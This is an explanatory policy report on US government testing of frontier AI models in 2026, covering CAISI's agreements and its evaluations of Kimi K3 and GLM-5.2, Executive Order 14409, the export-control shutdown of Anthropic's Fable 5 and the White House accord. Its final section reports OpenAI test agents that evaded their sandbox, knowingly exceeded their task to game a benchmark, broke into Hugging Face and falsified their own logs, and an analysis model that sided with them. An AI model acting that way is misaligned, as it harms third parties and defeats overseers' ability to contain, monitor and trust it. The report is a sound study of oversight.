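OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which the centre announced in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that the centre had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of putting rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. The centre's own work changed less, because it had been testing models all along.

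According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let CAISI test models before release and "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also cover joint research and testing after release. NIST does not mention weights, training records or internal logs, so CAISI may have much less than white-box access.

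The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Lutnick's task list of 2025 had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so this widened what it could do. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A small civilian team can therefore borrow the secret knowledge that Sunak's national security argument relied on. (The National Security Agency, or NSA, leads a separate set of classified cyber tests under the executive order of June 2026.)

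NIST claimed in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a respectable number for a small team. NIST did not list the models, and the total appears to include tests done after release, so outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI finished a test in time to influence a launch.

CAISI cannot delay a release. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to the centre. If CAISI had counted the four break-ins by Larkfield's fictional model, it could have told Larkfield and the other agencies, but Larkfield could still have launched the model.

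The American government has more power than its testers. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, imposed the export controls that made Anthropic disable its Mythos and Fable models in June. CAISI seems to have tested the model concerned only days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its work had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers and several business leaders. CAISI also played a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

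So the government could impose a severe consequence, but apparently did not base it on its own testers' findings. This gives developers little reason to keep their promises, because they cannot tell which test result or broken commitment would lead to a ban. In an August letter released by Senator Warner's office (2026), five Democratic senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and asked for a clear public framework.

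### The evaluation of Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, after which anyone could download and modify it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out while the weights were still unpublished, which gave defenders some warning.

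The testers used ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures exploit development, or turning a software flaw into a usable attack. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 24%. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which means getting the target to run any program the attacker chooses. The strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks.

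That gap is much too large to be luck. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, no successes in 41 attempts would rule out a true success rate above about 7%, and the strongest models succeeded almost half the time. A security team could learn from this result that Kimi K3 was the most dangerous freely available model for this kind of work, but well behind the best American ones.

CAISI and AISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with both "without pushback".

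The testers disclosed several limits to their assessment. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall ability was less certain because it relied on ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers cannot do. The results therefore probably understate how useful Kimi K3 would be to a criminal relative to a better-protected American product.

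In November 2025 CAISI had already tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics, and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had also found that the model's overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber tasks GLM-5.2 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

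These reports are useful to anyone deciding whether to use a Chinese model, but they provide little evidence about whether American or Chinese developers keep their promises. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, had still not published a safety framework, so CAISI had no company threshold to compare its results with.

### Dismissals and the halt to public reports

CAISI had three leaders within four months in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

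The White House was taking more control of what CAISI made public. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order. In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some administration officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

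The halt was only partial, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have wanted to stop only reports on American models, or they may have made exceptions. By November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported simply that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd (2026) praised CAISI's work on Chinese models and asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" and to have it work with the NSA. On 13 August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of the announcement and the changes of director.

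Khanna (2026) was particularly concerned that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna writes in one question that the White House ousted both directors, but elsewhere in the letter he writes that Fall resigned, which matches press reports.

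In October the administration decided to move CAISSI's leadership to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, says that three senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the move was not simply a takeover. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

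Less than two weeks after that story, the White House dismissed Cairncross. IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced him. It is unclear whether she will let the centre publish again.

### Expertise on $10 million a year

Kratsios conceded at a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government and agreed that this would take more money. Congress had given CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years.

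Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Even by that estimate, AISI has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times as many staff.

CAISI has nevertheless hired some excellent people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. Its testers found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and published the GLM-5.2 report only 22 days after that model's release. These results are good evidence that a government can do at least some of this work.

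CAISI's visible contribution is still much smaller than AISI's. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses in confidence, but a team a third the size of AISI's would probably find fewer. The British example suggests that a government willing to pay for expertise can get it.

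CAISI would need time and stable leadership, as well as a larger budget, to develop better ways of testing AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. A test that checks whether the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

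Burns's dismissal probably made recruitment harder. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, and they now have reason to fear losing a government job over a dispute between that company and the president. Short tours of duty raise a different problem, because testers who expect to return to industry may not want to offend a future employer.

### Political control

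The second objection is that elected officials will use a testing body for their own purposes. The record is worse here than on the first objection. Within about six months, the White House removed a director, stopped most public reports and gained more direct control over senior staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter also draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

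Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result for political reasons, but the reports are unpublished, so outsiders have little chance of noticing if someone does. The government also has less incentive to publish bad news about American companies when it wants them to beat their Chinese rivals.

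Supporters of the move to the White House reply that the centre could get more attention there, and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this argument. CAISI was independent enough to test Anthropic's model, but too far from the president's advisers to have much say in what happened next. A tester can do more to hold a developer to its promises when its findings reach the people making the decision.

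But access to powerful people is useful only if they want to hear the findings, and it can end abruptly. One of the two officials chosen to supervise CAISSI's leaders lost his job about five weeks after the plan became public. More money also depends on Congress, where the centre already had support in both parties. In June, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill that would give it $20 million a year.

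Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because, FedScoop reports, nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer instead attributes the amendment's failure to a House rule that capped the funding at $20 million.

Secrecy has a better justification. Unlike a car safety agency's crash test results, a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could do harm if published, by showing criminals which attacks work. Budd accepted this when he asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

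This justifies withholding details, but not stopping the assessments. The Kimi K3 report gave scores, comparisons and limitations, which helped defenders judge how worried to be. CAISI could publish the same information about American models after their developers had fixed the weaknesses it found. Findings about Chinese propaganda are even easier to publish safely. The administration has also been secretive about how it tests models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give a nonprofit key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

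OpenAI asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs praised the centre's testing. This support may be sincere, but Hindustan Times cites analysts who thought companies might worry that national security officials would slow down their releases. Companies with that worry would have reason to prefer CAISI, which is a competent tester but can't block a launch.

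Obernolte's bill would write the centre's role into law, which would make the centre harder for a president to abolish. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it new powers. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. None of these moves would prevent a president from pressuring the centre. In the meantime, the bill would mostly let the centre continue its present work with more security and a little more money. A developer could still release a model that had failed the centre's tests.

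## The 2026 executive order and the White House accord

The White House halted CAISI's public reports in June 2026 while federal agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order created a second testing scheme, which is voluntary, like CAISI's, but classified. The NSA, which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, has the leading role. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. In September six companies signed an accord with Trump, promising to set up their own controls and hire auditors. The government had shown that it could force a model off the market, but neither the order nor the accord ties that power to a company's safety commitments.

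### One model's path through the order

The scheme is in Section 3 of the order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional company whose model can break into four of ten practice networks, decides to take part:

1. While the model is still in development, Larkfield asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
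2. Officials put the model through classified tests of its cyber abilities.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the results pass a threshold, after consulting other officials such as the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
4. If the model is covered, Larkfield gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets it.
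5. Larkfield and the government together choose the trusted partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Larkfield can then release the model to everyone else. It could have skipped all five steps, because Section 3 does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know whether a model will cross the threshold, because the criteria are classified. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so Larkfield might never learn exactly how its model did. Ropes & Gray also advises companies to review the confidentiality and intellectual property terms closely before they opt in.

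The order gives the government at most 30 days of early access. In May, Trump had walked away from a draft that would have given it 90, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just above the European code of practice's benchmark of 20. Some press reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, say the 30 days run until the public release. Under the order's text, they end when the other trusted partners get the model, so the public release may come later.

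The order does not define a trusted partner. An earlier section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access would help them, because a model that finds flaws in software is most useful to whoever runs it first. Early access would also be commercially valuable, and Ropes & Gray warns that some companies may get preferential access to the most capable models. In August, a month before the White House's request about British testers, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners.

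### What the order leaves out

The classified tests measure only cyber abilities. They would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. They also would not measure how readily a chatbot helps plan an attack with explosives, which GAO did measure. CAISI's own agreements with developers partly fill this gap because they also cover biological and chemical dangers.

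The order also gives no one the job of checking whether companies keep their promises. Larkfield has promised not to release a model that can break into three or more networks. If the NSA saw a Larkfield model break into four, its director would have to compare that result with the NSA's classified threshold, not with Larkfield's. If the NSA's threshold were five, the model would not be covered, and Larkfield could break its promise by releasing it after the federal test.

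There is also no penalty for a developer that declines to take part or whose model does badly. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, and criticised the lack of guidance on what would happen once testers had identified a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says dangerous models could slip through if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves it unclear what resources will be available for designing the tests.

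Most of the order is about protecting government networks, hospitals and banks from hackers with better tools, and early warning helps with that. The order was not meant to enforce safety commitments.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review it, but companies without an invitation did not see it.

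Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and said the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and there was no sign by early December that this had changed.

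The order requires the tests to be classified but does not require the framework to be secret or public. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the administrative rules, such as who may handle a company's model, how partners are chosen and what officials do after a worrying result. Publishing those rules would let Congress and the public judge how strict the scheme is without revealing the tests.

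### The NSA's conflicting roles

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and judges models by it. If the tests are badly designed, no outsider has both the information and the expertise to notice. The article slightly overstates the concentration of power, because the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for designing the tests. But all three bodies are part of the executive branch, and the NSA director makes the final decision.

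The article proposes two remedies. First, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from among its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict work for others, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud computing services after an outside assessment. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

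Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would make favouritism easier to spot. The assessors are a more limited improvement. They would be independent of developers but would depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, and a research centre may be reluctant to tell its main funder that the funder's test is poor. The reviews would also take longer. The article describes this delay as manageable, but it could use up a good part of a 30-day window.

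Another objection is that a security agency has its own uses for the models it tests. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group, quotes a critic who worries that governments will use the harmful capabilities that companies build and test. This worry is reasonable because, according to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum three days after the order that directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA may therefore want to use the same model whose dangers it is assessing.

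If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA might prefer to exploit the flaw against foreign targets before anyone repairs it. It might also judge a developer leniently if it hopes to get that developer's next model. But because the NSA breaks into networks itself, it knows better than most civilians which attacks work. Its expertise and its conflict of interest both come from this work, so a government that wants the expertise needs someone else to check how the agency uses it. The research centres would not fully solve this problem, because they would report to the same officials.

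### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter as ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including the company's foreign employees.

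The legal basis was export control, which usually governs sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) refers only to "national security authorities". According to RUSI, the government justified the order by citing concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, wording from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the letter covered Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

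CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A company that had verified its users' nationality could perhaps have kept serving some of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers to consider whether they need such controls.

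The two sides disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, meaning a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, but it understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak. The evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. GAO's tests that spring had shown that a jailbreak would not make Fable 5 unusual. The government needed to show that this one gave an attacker much more than rival products did.

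The suspension lasted roughly 18 days. Midway through, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended the G7 summit in France, where news emerged that the company and the White House were working on a way to assess how severe flaws in AI models are. RUSI reports that Trump then said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. According to Forlini, the government worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. It is unclear what Anthropic changed or what standard the models had to meet.

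### A voluntary scheme backed by a threat

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch but limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days after the limited release began.

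*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events made the order's scheme voluntary in name only, because any developer that receives a request now knows what happened to Anthropic. RUSI similarly observes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". It adds that developers have a commercial reason to cooperate, because a good relationship with the security agencies can lead to contracts.

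This argument makes a convincing case that companies were under pressure, but a weaker one that the pressure changed what they did. OpenAI had been giving models to government testers since 2024 and might have agreed to a short delay anyway. "Licensing" may also be too generous a word, because an applicant for a licence can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal, while developers had no published standard to meet.

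The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It worries mainly that a president could abuse this power by secretly holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so even a well-founded order against Anthropic would have looked to some people like retaliation.

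The shutdown shows that a state can impose a serious consequence on a developer within hours. But nobody publicly accused Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment, so other companies can learn little from the shutdown about what will happen if they break theirs. It could also make them less candid. If Larkfield discovers a jailbreak in its own model, it has to consider that reporting the flaw to the government might lead to a shutdown that it could avoid by staying quiet.

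Export controls are also a poor tool for enforcing safety commitments. They restrict who may use a technology, so a company could comply with an order like Lutnick's and still run a dangerous model internally with American staff. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

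### The accord of 29 September

Trump chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts its length at under 400 words. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four undertakings. Each company is to:

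1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways";
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended;
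4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed.

An important improvement over the White House commitments of 2023 is that the accord's controls apply during training as well as after release. They can therefore cover internal use, which the 2023 testing promise did not. The 2023 commitments also did not require developers to report problems to a board committee.

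The accord is weaker in other ways. It does not repeat the 2023 promise of public reports, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. It does not require a company to give the government a model or the auditor's findings, and it sets no level of danger at which a company has to stop. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The participating companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves.

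The phrase "as intended" could also make an audit easy to pass. Suppose Larkfield installs a monitor that raises an alarm only when a model contacts more than 1,000 outside computers. If the model broke into four networks without reaching that number, the monitor would raise no alarm, and an auditor who checked only whether it worked as intended would find nothing wrong. To be useful, an audit would also have to assess whether the control was good enough, and the accord contains no standard for judging that.

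Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Both descriptions are reasonable, because audits that reach the board could reveal problems that managers would rather ignore, but only if the board wants to know about them.

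The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. The text says that turning the four steps into law may make sense over time, and the companies say they are committed to the steps either way. That declaration would make it embarrassing for a company to abandon the controls later, but the accord gives nobody the power to penalize a company that did.

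### Who monitors the accord

According to InfoCom's Greek report *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026), Trump said that companies have an incentive to watch themselves and one another because their future is at stake. This argument has some merit, since a disaster at one company would probably lead to regulation of the others and public anger at them. But rivals cannot see each other's internal tests, so they would often learn of a failure at the same time as everyone else.

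On the day of the signing, Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he announced the force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead in AI. That is a different job from auditing companies, and the two could conflict if an audit gave a reason to slow down.

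The Force has nevertheless made the accord more specific. On 3 December its members met representatives of the six companies, including SpaceX for xAI, and agreed on dates. The White House announced the following milestones, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

| Undertaking | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for introducing them by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
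| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord |

The dates make part of the accord testable. Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will find it hard to argue that the promise meant something else. The dates do not make the controls themselves easier to check, because each company sets its own minimum standards and its own board reviews compliance. The White House statement mentions no penalty for missing a date.

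### Compulsory testing in Congress

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, responded to the accord by asking Congress to require testing, evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced models. According to InfoCom, he argued that the companies themselves had warned that the technology was moving faster than its safeguards. Trump prefers voluntary assessments and argues that a national slowdown would hurt the economy and let China catch up. This argument is stronger against a long pause than against a test of a few weeks, which companies have already accepted several times without falling behind.

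Several proposals existed before the November elections. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, which would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. The bill is mainly about discrimination, so it would do little to show whether a model can break into a network. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act addresses frontier safety more directly, with provisions on transparency, assessment and security testing. The Center for American Progress mentions two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address dangerous models and the government's power to restrict them.

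None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then expires. Supporters will have to reintroduce expired bills and find new votes in committee. For now, developers have no general federal duty to submit frontier models for testing before release.

Requiring developers to submit models would close the first gap that the Congressional Research Service identified, because a major developer could no longer decline to take part. But like Peter Kyle's proposal in Britain, this requirement alone would provide no way to stop the launch of a model that tested badly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider adding a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

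The Commerce Department has already used a similar power without those protections, so a law of this kind would give the state less new power than opponents of regulation might think. It would have required officials to state what was wrong with Fable 5 and allowed Anthropic to ask a judge whether the flaw justified the order.

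## Incidents that began inside the companies

A power to restrict unsafe releases would not have prevented the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In June, another internal OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and Australia's government did not hear about it for 84 days.

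### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber filters to see what the models could do, and tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied them with software packages.

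According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, this behaviour dates back to May. Agents in training began leaving one another messages on the server on 12 May. By 26 May, some had reached the internet and used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

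On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic took the server down. Responders did not discover until 5 July, after the outage, that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight, Universal Time.

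Some employees knew about the message board two weeks before the attack, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. From 11 to 13 July they went much further into the company's systems, ran their own commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

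Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to go public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face because they had also attacked OpenAI, as *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out. On 19 July an alert led responders to agents that were taking over part of the company's research infrastructure. The agents had left behind files that included credentials for Hugging Face, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Also on 20 July, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal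 breach* (Axios, 2026) still attributed the attack to an unnamed "AI agent framework". OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

### What METR and Redwood Research were allowed to see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI chose the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

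The investigators were free to describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' full written reasoning, and about 1.2 million message board entries. Nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. OpenAI had restricted access to the main model, so the investigators could not run it, and they could not search the company's systems themselves.

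The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and found that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share they had at about 30%. It then invited them back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. This time they could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. (At the 95% confidence level, that means a true share of at least about 95%.)

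On the third visit, the investigators learned from the extra data that agents had falsified parts of their own records, so some transcripts showed commands or results that differed from what had happened. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. A regulator who relies on a company's logs would also be unable to rule out hidden falsification.

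Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files sent between them. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as are an estimated 30–40% of the tasks in ExploitGym. These agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to generate the right answers. But they expected an automated check of how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that check. OpenAI was not running one, so the agents could have received full marks for the answers they already had.

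OpenAI gives a slightly different motive, that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. The investigators add that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway because it would help the group. Clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough for a model that knowingly exceeds its limits, though they may help one that misunderstands them.

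OpenAI's report covers much that the investigators could not examine, including the events of May, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The investigators' remit did not include checking that claim, and they did not see the report before OpenAI published it.

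The investigators acknowledge two weaknesses in their investigation. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

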